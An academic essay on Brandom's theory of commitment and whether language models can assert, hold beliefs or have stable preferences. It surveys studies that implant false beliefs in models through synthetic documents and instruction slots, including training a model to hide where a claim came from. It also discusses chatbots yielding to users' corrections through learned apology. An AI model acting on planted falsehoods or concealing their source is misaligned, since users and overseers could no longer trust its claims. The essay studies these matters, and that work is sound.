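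Even speakers can be wrong about what another speaker is committed to. Suppose Sam wrongly thought that copper glows in the dark. He would then take Nora to be committed to the claim that the penny glows, but she would not be. A whole community can make this mistake. When everyone thought that whales were fish, they would have taken a sailor who reported a whale to be committed to the claim that there was a fish. He was in fact committed to the claim that there was a mammal, although nobody knew it.

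No official scorebook records what each speaker is really committed to. Anyone who says that Sam has the score wrong is keeping her own score, and may be wrong too. There can still be a fact about what Nora is committed to, and not just various opinions about it. Similarly, every map is made by someone who might be mistaken, and we correct one map by making another, but a map can still show a river in the wrong place.

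### Brandom on apes and machines

Apes live in groups with ranks, and they seem to treat some behaviour as out of place. Frápolli and Wischin (2019), in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*, report an interview in which Frápolli asked Brandom whether apes might therefore have some conceptual content. He replied that a "sharp, bright line" separates sapience from its absence, and that apes are on the side without it. He accepts that the psychologist Michael Tomasello has shown that some primates follow norms. But he sees no evidence that they keep separate track of commitments and entitlements, or of how either passes between claims and between individuals. He says Tomasello agreed that what chimpanzees do is not yet language in this sense.

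The line may not have to be sharp. Brandom lists several abilities, and a creature might have only some of them, or have them only where food is concerned. He admits that his pragmatism generally gives him reason to avoid sharp distinctions, but here he follows his rationalism and draws one.

Brandom is more open about machines. He sees no reason in principle why a computer could not take part in discursive practices, and he rejects the argument, which he associates with Searle, that artificial intelligence is impossible without sentience. Brandom separates the question of whether a computer could join our practice and use words we have made meaningful from the question of whether a group of computers, interacting only with one another, could give their own messages meaning. He thinks the second would be harder. He says computers are already "second-class members" of our community, because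 we use them to extend our senses and treat them as reporters. The interview took place in July 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

The greatest obstacle Brandom sees is that a new fact can spoil a good inference. If you strike a dry match, it will light, unless there is no oxygen in the room. Someone who reasons well ignores the oxygen until there is a reason to think about it. In 2018 Brandom thought it unclear whether neural networks would be good at this kind of reasoning.

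In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* (2007), which became part of his book *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom argues at more length that this is hard to program. Someone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by following a set of steps that combines the two. Brandom asks whether a program could similarly combine abilities that creatures without language can have to produce the ability to talk. He doubts it, because a speaker has to adjust her other beliefs whenever she acquires a new one.

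To do this, she has to ignore almost everything she could think about. Jerry Fodor illustrated the problem by calling every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Each time the fridge starts up, the particles in your floor become fridgeons, but you don't stop to check whether the floor will still hold you. Creatures without language can't think about fridgeons, so they have never had to ignore them. Brandom concludes that we have no reason to expect that this new kind of ignoring could be built from the abilities such creatures have.

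Brandom doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive, and his own example shows a weakness in it. People who can only multiply and subtract can't divide, but the ability to divide can still be built from those two abilities. So the fact that no creature without language can ignore fridgeons doesn't show that this ability can't be built from simpler ones. A neural network computes its output through a very large number of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition. If such a network turned out to revise its beliefs as a speaker does, Brandom's doubt would be mistaken.

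Davidson thought that even perfect conversation would leave open whether a machine meant anything. Brandom disagrees here too. He sees no point in denying that something is really talking if nobody could ever tell it from a person, however long and wide-ranging the conversation. The parrot would fail this test because it could not answer follow-up questions.

### Whether practice explains commitment

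Brandom presents his theory as a kind of pragmatism, which holds that an account of what words mean has to fit how people use them. He suggests that this is a reason to start with inference, since inferring is something people do. MacFarlane objects that asserting is also something people do, and that truth is in some sense a standard for assertions. Davidson explains meaning through truth, and his theory has to fit use just as much as Brandom's does.

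MacFarlane adds that the scoring rules don't depend on whether anyone has inferred anything. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, Tom can regain his entitlement by saying that it is a red Winesap. This works even if that wasn't his reason for thinking it ripe, and even if he doesn't see the connection, because the scorekeeper sees it.

Brandom's theory might still have an advantage if he could define commitment entirely in terms of what people do or may do. MacFarlane tries several such definitions. Being committed to a claim can't be an obligation to assert it and everything that follows from it, since no one could ever finish doing that. It also can't just be an obligation to show, when challenged, that one is entitled to the commitment, because that definition already uses the idea of commitment. Brandom also says that we attribute commitments by being ready to punish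 people who have commitments without entitlement, but to apply this we already need to know what entitlement to a commitment is.

In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) doubts that commitment is a normative notion and rejects Brandom's comparison of commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission. A citizen can have an obligation to pay her taxes, but as MacFarlane remarks, it is hard to say what it would be to have an obligation to the claim that frogs are amphibians.

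Brandom's best reply comes from his comparison of commitments with strikes in baseball. A strike is not an obligation, and nobody could define it without mentioning the rest of the game. We understand strikes by learning what counts as one, how they change the score, and that a batter with three strikes is out. We can understand commitments in the same way. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, also defends a reading of *Making It Explicit* that avoids circularity without reducing norms to something else, though he has to correct Brandom's description of the project.

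This saves the theory, but pragmatism is then no longer a reason to prefer it to Davidson's. If commitment gets its sense from its place in a larger account, so does truth in Davidson's theory. Someone can therefore accept that meaning depends on use and still deny that beliefs are commitments.

### Whether animals and infants have beliefs

Brandom writes that a dog waiting at the door believes his master is home, and believes it of Ben, who is his master, even though Brandom's account seems to imply that the dog doesn't believe anything. The dog doesn't really have our concepts of a master or a home, because most of their implications and contrasts mean nothing to him. Even so, his belief that his master is home differs in content from his belief that his master is about to feed him. Brandom counts all this as practical intentionality and denies the dog only discursive belief.

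This reply makes the view more plausible but less striking. If discursive belief by definition requires the ability to make claims, then of course the dog doesn't have it. The interesting question is whether the two kinds of belief differ as much as Brandom thinks. The chimpanzees in Uganda gave up a choice after discovering that the noise they had taken for food came from a stone. They seem to have told good evidence from bad, which is much of what a grasp of entitlement involves, without claiming anything.

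Brandom can answer that the chimpanzees changed their own behaviour but did not treat one another as having lost the right to a claim. This does distinguish chimpanzees from people. But a critic can accept that beliefs must be able to support or conflict with one another, and still ask why these relations have to show up in conversation. A chimpanzee whose choices fit these relations seems to have beliefs that are connected in the right way. If Brandom says that only a practice with others can make a response incorrect, he needs to argue for this, and he faces the difficulties Davidson faced over the second observer.

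Infants raise a different problem, because they do become speakers. A two-year-old who says "ball gone" can answer "Where did it go?" but probably not "How do you know?" Brandom grants that understanding a claim comes in degrees, and that a speaker need not know everything that follows from what she says. The child's parents already treat her remarks as claims, correct some of them, and ask for reasons before she can give any, which is part of how she learns to give them. So even if there is a bright line between kinds of practice, it may be hard to tell when any one child crosses it.

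### How scorekeeping could begin

If people have discursive beliefs only because others keep score on them, and keeping score already requires discursive beliefs, it is hard to see how anyone first came to have them. Brandom answers with a story about early humans who beat with sticks anyone trying to enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a rare tree. The leaf becomes a licence to enter. Beating people requires only practical intentionality, so nobody needs to think "he has no right to go in". Later, the tribe might reward someone with a leaf even if he has no interest in the hut, and the reward is then a change in what he may do.

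The story shows how a tribe could come to treat things as allowed or forbidden. Punishment may not be enough even for this, since an electric fence also hurts whatever touches it without making the touching incorrect. The beatings differ from the fence in at least one way, because the beaters can go wrong. If a man beats someone who did show a leaf, the others may punish him. *Making It Explicit* discusses the source of norms in its first chapter, which *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls one of the least satisfactory parts of the book.

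A larger gap remains between licences and claims, because Brandom requires speakers to distinguish commitment from entitlement. His story about the hut doesn't explain how this distinction arose, but warning calls might. Suppose that when one member of a group gives the call for a leopard, the others rely on his authority and run without looking for themselves. If he often calls when there is no leopard, they stop running, and his calls no longer entitle anyone to anything. But if he calls and then goes on eating in a tree, they might still drive him out of it, because he isn't acting as his own call requires. They would be treating him as committed to something they no longer think he is entitled to, before any of them could say so.

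Brandom does not think every later step needs an explanation of this kind. People can learn to do new things by training, even when no set of instructions would build the new ability out of the old ones. A child who can already babble and point learns to name things because adults respond to her and she adjusts to their responses. This describes how children enter a practice that adults already have, but it doesn't explain how the first speakers learned, since they had nobody to train them.

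## Whether language models can undertake commitments

Unlike Brandom's parrot, a chatbot can tell you what follows from calling an apple red. Brandom also requires a speaker to keep score, which means tracking what each party has said, and to be bound by her own claims and answer for them. A chatbot might draw the right inferences and keep score without being bound by what it says.

### A claim that comes back

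Suppose Nora is visiting a city and tells a chatbot that she leaves on Tuesday evening. It says the museum is open on Monday and suggests she go then and have lunch in the café there. When she asks how it knows, it answers that the museum opens every day except Christmas Day. She replies that a notice on the museum door says "Closed on Mondays". The chatbot says it was wrong, removes the lunch from the plan, and moves the visit to Tuesday morning because she leaves that evening. Later, in a new conversation, she asks whether the museum is open on Monday, and the chatbot says it is.

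| Step | Drawing inferences | Tracking what each party has said | Being bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes the claim | Shown: it builds a plan on the claim | Shown: the plan fits Nora's dates | Not shown |
| She challenges it | Shown: its reason supports the claim | Shown: it defends what it said earlier | Disputed: it gives a reason when asked |
| It withdraws the claim | Shown: it drops the lunch too | Shown: it takes account of when she leaves | Disputed: it gives up the claim and what depended on it |
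| The claim returns | Not tested | Not shown beyond one conversation | Disputed: it either breaks a commitment or never had one |

We can fill in the first two columns by watching what the chatbot does. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a way to measure part of this behavior. It assumes that asserting one thing obliges a speaker not to deny certain others. In one of its examples, a model that has answered "Paris" to one question must not answer "Portugal" or "Venezuela" to a related one. This applies only when both answers belong to the same kind of context. A model can accept a theorem in ordinary geometry and deny it in hyperbolic geometry without contradicting itself.

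A good score would be evidence that a model draws inferences well, but not that it has undertaken any commitments. Consistency does not require commitment, since two copies of a railway timetable never contradict each other and neither has undertaken a commitment.

The withdrawal looks like better evidence, but Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* explains it another way. During training, people preferred replies that admitted a mistake when a user pointed one out, so the model learned to produce an apology followed by a correction. Nora can test how much this explains by challenging a true claim. If the chatbot gives way just as readily when she has no evidence, the notice on the door probably had little to do with its withdrawal.

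*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) examines how Claude Sonnet revised a short answer about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad first made the model restate its position in more morally loaded terms, then asked it to suppose that a research finding contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not clearly acknowledge its withdrawals. One answer from one model is weak evidence, but it gives a reason to check whether models state which claims they are giving up or just write a new answer without them.

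It is harder to interpret what happens when the chatbot repeats the claim in a new conversation. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses a rule on which anyone who asserts something is committed to withdrawing it in any later context if it turns out to be untrue. If Nora is still dealing with the same party, the chatbot breaks this rule in the new conversation. But this failure doesn't show that the chatbot was never committed. If Sam had told Nora that the museum was open, taken it back, and then told her so again, she would have complained that he had already admitted his mistake. Her complaint would make sense only because he had broken a commitment.

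Leighton takes the chatbot's repetition of the error as a sign that it never really revised anything. Leighton calls language models norm-sensitive, because they adjust to norms, but not norm-responsible, because they don't recognise the norms as binding on them. Giving a chatbot notes from earlier conversations would not change this, since "retrieval is not ownership". The system would have to treat its earlier claims as its own and take responsibility for reconciling them with what it says now.

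It is hard to say what ownership would add to doing these things reliably. Suppose a chatbot with notes told Nora, without being asked, that it had given her the wrong opening hours on Saturday, and then corrected the plan it had made for her friend. It would be doing what Sam does when he owns up to a mistake. Leighton also requires self-awareness, but that is not part of Brandom's scoring rules, which can bind a speaker without her knowledge.

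### Playing the game

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system belongs to the space of reasons, the realm in which claims justify or conflict with one another, if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. The extreme complexity of neural networks does not prevent this. Nora can't follow what happens in Sam's brain either, but she can still ask him why he thinks the museum is closed.

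One objection is that the reason a chatbot gives for a claim may have nothing to do with how it arrived at that claim. Brandom's rules allow for this, since a good reason can restore a speaker's entitlement even if it wasn't her original one. But if a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, the applicant will want to know what actually led to the refusal, and a good reason thought of afterwards won't satisfy her. Perhaps cases like this are why Marchettoni thinks that placing AI systems in the space of reasons reopens the debate about whether people must be able to explain how such systems work.

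Marchettoni's argument depends on what it takes to play the game. A chess program plays chess even though nobody blames it for a blunder, because chess requires no penalty beyond the loss of its queen. Similarly, when Nora mentions the notice, she stops counting the chatbot as entitled to its claim, and it can't regain that entitlement by repeating itself. If commitments are like strikes in baseball, being bound by one may consist only of such changes in the score. *Making AI Intelligible* recommends the related strategy of setting aside whatever in our idea of assertion applies only to human beings and seeing whether the rest fits machines.

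But Brandom's players also keep score on one another, and Fenoglio denies that language models do this. The museum conversation gives us some reason to doubt that denial. If Nora had asked for a tour on Wednesday, the chatbot might well have reminded her that she was leaving on Tuesday, as a friend would to hold her to what she had said. Fenoglio can reply that if Nora changed her dates five times, she would owe the friend an explanation, but few people would think she owed the chatbot one.

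### From responsibility to testimony

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom's theory to argue that machines cannot make claims at all. Their argument runs:

1. To assert something is to perform an action for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything.

Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise, though for different reasons. Sparrow and Flenady's reason comes from Wittgenstein. They argue that we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to say that they feel remorse or that we have punished them. We tell remorse from irritation partly by a person's face and voice, but if someone said that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse, we would have no idea how to check. They add that their main argument doesn't depend on why someone accepts the second premise.

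They compare the output of AI systems to the squawks of Brandom's parrot. If the parrot is reliable, Nora can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument reading. But she can't take the parrot's word for it, because the parrot hasn't committed itself to any claim. Similarly, a chatbot's output can justify her beliefs only if some person vouches for the chatbot. That person needn't understand how it works, since watching it perform well over time may be enough. But if someone disputes the claim, the person who vouched for the chatbot can't escape responsibility by citing its output.

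Part of Sparrow and Flenady's case applies only to some systems. They grant that ChatGPT can sometimes report that a red thing is coloured and can't also be green, but object that it can't stop at a red light. They borrow an example from Brandom, in which a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't think to grab his favourite toy and run. He doesn't understand what he is saying, because he doesn't see what he should do if it is true. This objection is fair against a chatbot that only talks, but a driverless car does stop at red lights, and an agent that reports a missing file may go on to restore it. Sparrow and Flenady have to rely on their argument about responsibility alone to exclude systems like these.

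The word "responsible" seems to mean different things in Sparrow and Flenady's two premises. In Brandom's theory, a speaker is responsible if others can ask her for reasons and stop relying on her when she has none. The writers who deny that machines are responsible mean that machines don't deserve blame or punishment. A five-year-old who says the cat is in the garage is responsible in the first sense, since her brother can ask how she knows and tell her she was wrong when he finds the cat on the sofa. But nobody should punish her for the mistake. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she can at least feel embarrassed about it, and a machine can't. However, one of the penalties they mention for bad claims is exclusion from later discussions of the subject, and people can exclude a speaker who feels nothing about it.

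Their argument is about assertion. Even if it succeeds, we can conclude that chatbots have no beliefs only if we also accept Brandom's view that to believe something is to have the commitments speakers take on when they assert it.

### Conforming to a rule and responding to it

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that language models produce outputs that fit the rules of inference but do not respond to them as rules. In this respect, a model is like a door on a timer that locks at ten every night. A caretaker who locks up at ten may do the same thing, but he can also be late, and he knows that this would be a mistake. The paper that Sambrotta discusses bases this view of models on how they learn. Children learn to talk among people who treat their remarks as right or wrong and expect them to answer for what they say, whereas training adjusts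 a model until it reproduces statistical patterns. According to the paper, human feedback does not change this.

Sambrotta accepts that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and take back claims, but calls their outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts". The outputs have the form of assertions, but nobody undertakes a commitment, and users who treat them as real assertions engage in a kind of make-believe. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty considerations both for and against the claim that chatbots assert. Sambrotta cites them for the view that chatbots make proto-assertions, somewhat as young children do, and rejects it. A child partly grasps what follows from what, whereas on Sambrotta's view a model responds only to norms about which words occur together.

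Sambrotta relies on Brandom's criticism of regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. Brandom objects that this view leaves no room for a difference between what people do and what they ought to do. But we couldn't work out a person's commitments from a complete description of her habits either, and she still has commitments. According to Brandom, she has them because she takes part in a practice with others, so the fact that a model's outputs come from statistical regularities can't by itself show that the model has none. How a model learned to talk would matter if it affected how the model responded to challenges, but Sambrotta holds that no performance, however sophisticated, would be enough. Brandom is less strict, and would accept as enough a conversation that nobody could ever tell from a person's.

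Another argument against treating chatbots as speakers starts from the fact that speaking is a kind of acting. Warning or informing someone means pursuing a goal, and an artefact has only the goals that people give it, whereas even a simple organism works to keep itself alive. This may be a reason to deny that chatbots perform speech acts, but it can't help us decide whether they have intentions, because it assumes that they don't.

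*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) avoids this assumption. It argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. Since understanding other minds requires a theory of what causes what, the paper concludes that models can't understand other minds and therefore can't perform speech acts. The premise about causes is more plausible for a model that has only processed text than for an agent that changes one line of a program, runs it again and uses the result to find a fault.

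### Describing models in Brandom's terms

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) uses Brandom's theory differently, to describe how models trained only on text handle meaning. In one example, a model processes the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", and its internal activity links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". The model can connect "it" only with earlier words, not with an actual pig, and Brandom also explains words like "it" through their links to earlier ones. The comparison isn't perfect, since his theory is about whole propositions, while a neural network works with continuous quantities.

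This doesn't show that models have beliefs. A biologist can likewise describe an ant colony in terms of costs and investments without supposing that any ant has invested anything. Arai and Tsugawa say they can remain neutral about mental content in language models, and leave open whether models are sapient in Brandom's sense. They write in one place that a model expresses its beliefs when it calls a sentence true, but their comparison gives no reason to take this literally.

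Arai and Tsugawa also suggest that negative feedback during training acts as a sanction, and that people and models together establish what is correct. If so, people would already be holding models to their claims. But someone who marks one reply as worse than another doesn't ask the model for a reason or let it defend the reply. Raters may also prefer a false answer. Arai and Tsugawa accept that if every "Apples are red" in the training text became "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably say the same. They conclude that truth for a chatbot depends on agreement in its interactions with people. In the game Brandom describes, however, everyone can be wrong together, as people were when they thought whales were fish. A museum that is closed on Mondays would still be closed even if everyone who rated the chatbot's replies preferred to hear that it was open.

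Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that debates about whether a model's words refer to things leave the question of factuality largely unresolved. A model may refer successfully but still produce false or unstable claims. Nora's chatbot can refer to the right museum in both conversations, but she still has to find out which claim about Monday it stands by. Poibeau therefore shifts attention from reference to commitment and accountability. So even someone who agrees with Koch that a model's names refer to the usual things has reason to ask whether anyone can hold the model to what it says.

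### What would count as being held to a claim

Nora can correct the chatbot, but she can also correct a satnav by updating its maps. She can stop asking the chatbot about opening hours, just as she would stop relying on a clock that was often wrong. Unlike the clock, the chatbot can try to regain her trust by showing her the museum's website. This makes loss of standing a better model than punishment for being held to a claim. Loss of standing belongs to the game of giving reasons, and a speaker can lose standing without feeling pain.

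A chatbot counts as being held to a claim only if the loss also makes a difference to what it does next. Suppose that after its mistake, an assistant with notes and web access checked a museum's website before telling anyone the opening hours. It said so when asked, and it stood by what it found if the other person had no evidence against it. Anyone who denied that the assistant was bound by its claims would need to say what more Sam does when he is bound by his. The most natural answer is that Sam minds being wrong, but a follower of Brandom cannot easily give this answer, because Brandom does not think that artificial intelligence must be sentient.

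In practice, people who lose out because of a chatbot's mistake turn to the company behind it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* cites a case in which a judge held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger, and suggests treating chatbots as if they were the company's agents. The company's liability doesn't settle whether the chatbot has itself undertaken a commitment, because an airline is liable both for a clerk who gives wrong advice, and who has therefore made a claim she ought to take back, and for a misprinted timetable, which hasn't claimed anything.

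Legal status doesn't settle whether language models can undertake commitments. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* observes that nobody can hold AI agents themselves accountable as long as they are not legal persons. It suggests that responsibility might lie with whoever trained the model, deployed the agent or designed the environment in which it "spoke". But a slave in ancient Rome could make assertions and defend them, even though nobody could sue him and his owner had to answer for damage he did.

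A company can also be responsible for what a chatbot does without being committed to what it says. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, argue that companies are morally responsible when the use of their chatbots leads to harm, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how users engage with them. A zoo is responsible for an escaped tiger on similar grounds, although the tiger makes no assertions on the zoo's behalf. An airline may be speaking through a chatbot it set up to answer questions about fares. But a general chatbot may tell one user that a museum is open on Mondays and another that it is closed, so if its maker asserted everything it said, the maker would often contradict itself. Sambrotta also rejects the idea that chatbots speak for someone else, because in a typical conversation no clearly identifiable person or body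 bears responsibility for the content.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that treating chatbots as someone's proxies doesn't solve the problem. A speaker who asserts something takes on a responsibility to the listener. If someone tells Nora that the museum is open, she can ask that person for a reason. If a chatbot tells her, the company behind it can't give her a reason if it has never heard of the museum. Löhr thinks the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots don't really speak, and we are fundamentally mistaken about what they produce, or we need to broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

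Broadening the concept of commitment to include chatbots would not by itself enable them to undertake commitments, just as putting pigs on trial did not make them answerable for what they did. Chatbots can at least give reasons when asked. It is less certain that a chatbot that has accepted a correction from one user will still accept it when another user asks.

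## Whether a language model's attitudes are stable, and whose they are

Nora's chatbot accepted the information in the notice on the museum door in one conversation, then repeated its original mistake in the next. If the same speaker took part in both conversations, it went back on what it had accepted, but if each conversation had its own speaker, the first changed its mind and the second was never told about the notice.

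The difference matters to Davidson, interpretationists and Brandom because their accounts all require attitudes that cohere with one another and a subject who has them.

### Implanted beliefs

What a model says is hard to trace to particular sentences in its training text, so researchers can instead implant a belief themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

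They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. It had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed, and they had another model argue with it over four turns. The trained models mostly kept to the implanted claims throughout. Models that had only received a claim in their instructions also used it in the tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged.

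An interpreter has good reason to say that the trained model believes cakes bake at 450°F. Someone who thinks the model has only learned to write like the invented documents can explain the maintenance budget only by saying that the model writes whatever would fit a world in which cakes bake at 450°F. If that holds across enough subjects, this explanation leads to the same predictions as attributing the belief, and an interpretationist will take it as an account of how the model acquired the belief.

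Training was less effective at instilling belief in claims that contradict basic science. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the cube in physics problems, but identified the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that made it. Perhaps it believes the false law but abandons it under scrutiny, or perhaps it believes the true law and solves problems like a student who writes what the examiner wants. To decide between these explanations, it would help to know which law the model would use in a program that had to land a simulated spacecraft.

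Looking inside the models did not settle such cases. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most of the implanted claims as true. The researchers also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, and it succeeded with all but the most plausible claims. But they warn that this probe may have picked up a quirk of the invented documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

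Davidson took willingness to change one's mind on better evidence as a sign that someone grasps the idea of truth, so standing firm in an argument is also an odd measure of belief for his followers. A baker who insisted through four rounds of good objections that 450°F was the right temperature would certainly believe it, but he would show little concern for whether it was true.

### Beliefs supplied by the instructions

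Training on one claim changes the network, so the belief shows up in every conversation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one network that would believe whatever claim they put in a labelled slot in its instructions. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each claim before its documents, then tested it on claims that were not in its training data. They counted a reply as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and mentioned the slot in neither its reply nor its written reasoning.

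On simple questions, the original network passed this test 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The researchers also used a method that translates a network's internal activity into words. When the original network processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" tended to appear. In the trained network, these words appeared no more often for false claims than for true ones.

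The model gave up these beliefs more easily than individually trained ones when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. An interpreter could say that the model believed the claim weakly, or that it had learned to treat the slot as an order to go along with its contents. The translated activity is evidence against the possibility that the model silently notes the falsehood and plays along, but not against the possibility that it has stopped checking. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot. They admit that training on one of their own measures makes the results harder to trust.

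Suppose one user's slot contains "cakes bake at 450°F" and another's contains "cakes bake at 350°F". The same network can then act on both claims at once, in two conversations. If these are beliefs, each is better attributed to its own conversation than to the network. The belief that Slocum and colleagues implanted, however, could belong to the network as a whole.

### Preferences that form a ranking

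Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models could answer only A or B. The researchers presented the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer, and then fitted scores to the outcomes. If outcome x has an average score μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, and y has μ<sub>y</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub>, the probability of choosing x over y is

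Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the averages are one unit apart and each spread is one unit, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

Such scores fit the choices well only if the choices rarely form a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1 per cent. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

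GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had to lean one way, but answered "No preference" for every pair when that option was available.

They conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask. But a model with no leaning would answer forced questions at random, and its scores would be roughly equal. An employer may say he'd be happy with any of the candidates, yet pick a man every time he has to choose. So the forced answers do reveal something about GPT-4o, though perhaps only a bias that affects nothing else it does. The neutral answer could likewise express real indifference or be a polite formula learned in training.

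One test is whether the ranking affects other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to the choices of seven models, and the scores correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the models that if a piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three other models compared the pieces without being told what the sponsor had promised.

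The panel preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. But when the researchers simply urged a model to do its best, the panel preferred its work 76.8 per cent of the time. Models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with nothing at stake.

A conscientious translator might also do equally good work whoever received the prize money, but then urging her to try harder should not improve it. Perhaps the models did not believe in the sponsor, but the promise had some influence on them, because the quality of their work fell when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and preferences might matter more in longer work. For the models they did test, "tends to pick x over y when asked" fits the evidence better than "wants x more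 than y".

### Candidates for the subject

In the sentence "The model believes that cakes bake at 450°F", "the model" could refer to several things. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates, including those in Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Chalmers rejects the trained network because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across settings for any one description of its attitudes to fit.

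A copy running on particular hardware is at least a concrete thing, but there may be no single machine that handles all of Nora's conversation and nothing else. A company may send her first message to a machine in New York and her next to one in Texas, and each machine may be handling other people's conversations at the same time.

This is a reason to identify the subject with the network as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. But if the company switched networks halfway through, the conversation would have two subjects, one after the other. Chalmers therefore prefers a thread, his term for a series of such runs in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this covers the mechanics and leaves out experience. That would be a serious omission in a theory of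 consciousness, but neither Brandom nor an interpretationist makes experience a condition of belief.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss Jonathan Birch's view that the lasting partner in a conversation with a language model is an illusion. The network runs separately for each new token, and the runs are linked, in his view, only by the transcript and the unchanging network. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on internal results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on earlier tokens through 64,000 separate links. But the same network could work out those results again from the transcript, so it is unclear whether they preserve anything beyond what the transcript and the network already provide. Birch's objection is also weaker against attributing beliefs to a model than against attributing consciousness to it, because a man with no memory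 who reliably looked up his address in a notebook could be said to believe that he lived there.

Separate conversations have no such link unless the system stores notes. Shanahan raised this with the chatbot Claude by supposing he was having a similar conversation with another copy of it in a second window. He finds merit in the images Claude used to describe its situation, but he does not think we need to treat them as reports of an inner life.

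### One network playing two astronomers

The remaining possibility is that the attitudes belong to the persona. Suppose a teacher opens two conversations with the same network and asks it to play Ptolemy in one and Copernicus in the other.

| Question | As Ptolemy | As Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Does the earth move? | No, it rests at the centre | Yes, it goes round the sun once a year |
| Why does the sun rise? | The sun travels round the earth every day | The earth turns |
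| Why does Mars sometimes seem to go backwards? | Mars moves on a small circle, whose centre travels round the earth | The earth overtakes Mars |

If we attribute all these answers to the network, it believes both that the earth moves and that it doesn't, and we can't predict what it will say next. If we instead attribute each column to a persona, each persona's beliefs are consistent, and we can predict how it will answer new questions. When the teacher asks why the earth's motion doesn't leave the clouds behind, Copernicus will say that the air moves with the earth, and Ptolemy will say that there is no motion to explain. Mazeika and colleagues similarly used one network to simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages on American policies, and the simulated preferences separated left from right.

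But consistency means little if we can invent a new persona whenever two answers conflict. We could say that the model trained on false physics contains a problem-solver who believes the cube law and a critic who rejects it, although nobody asked it to play two parts. A man who tells his doctor that he has stopped smoking and his friends that he hasn't is still one man. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman require an interpretation to predict well with fairly simple attitudes and without dividing the system into too many parts. The astronomers meet this standard because we know in advance from the teacher's instructions which persona is speaking, and each persona's beliefs predict its answers to new questions.

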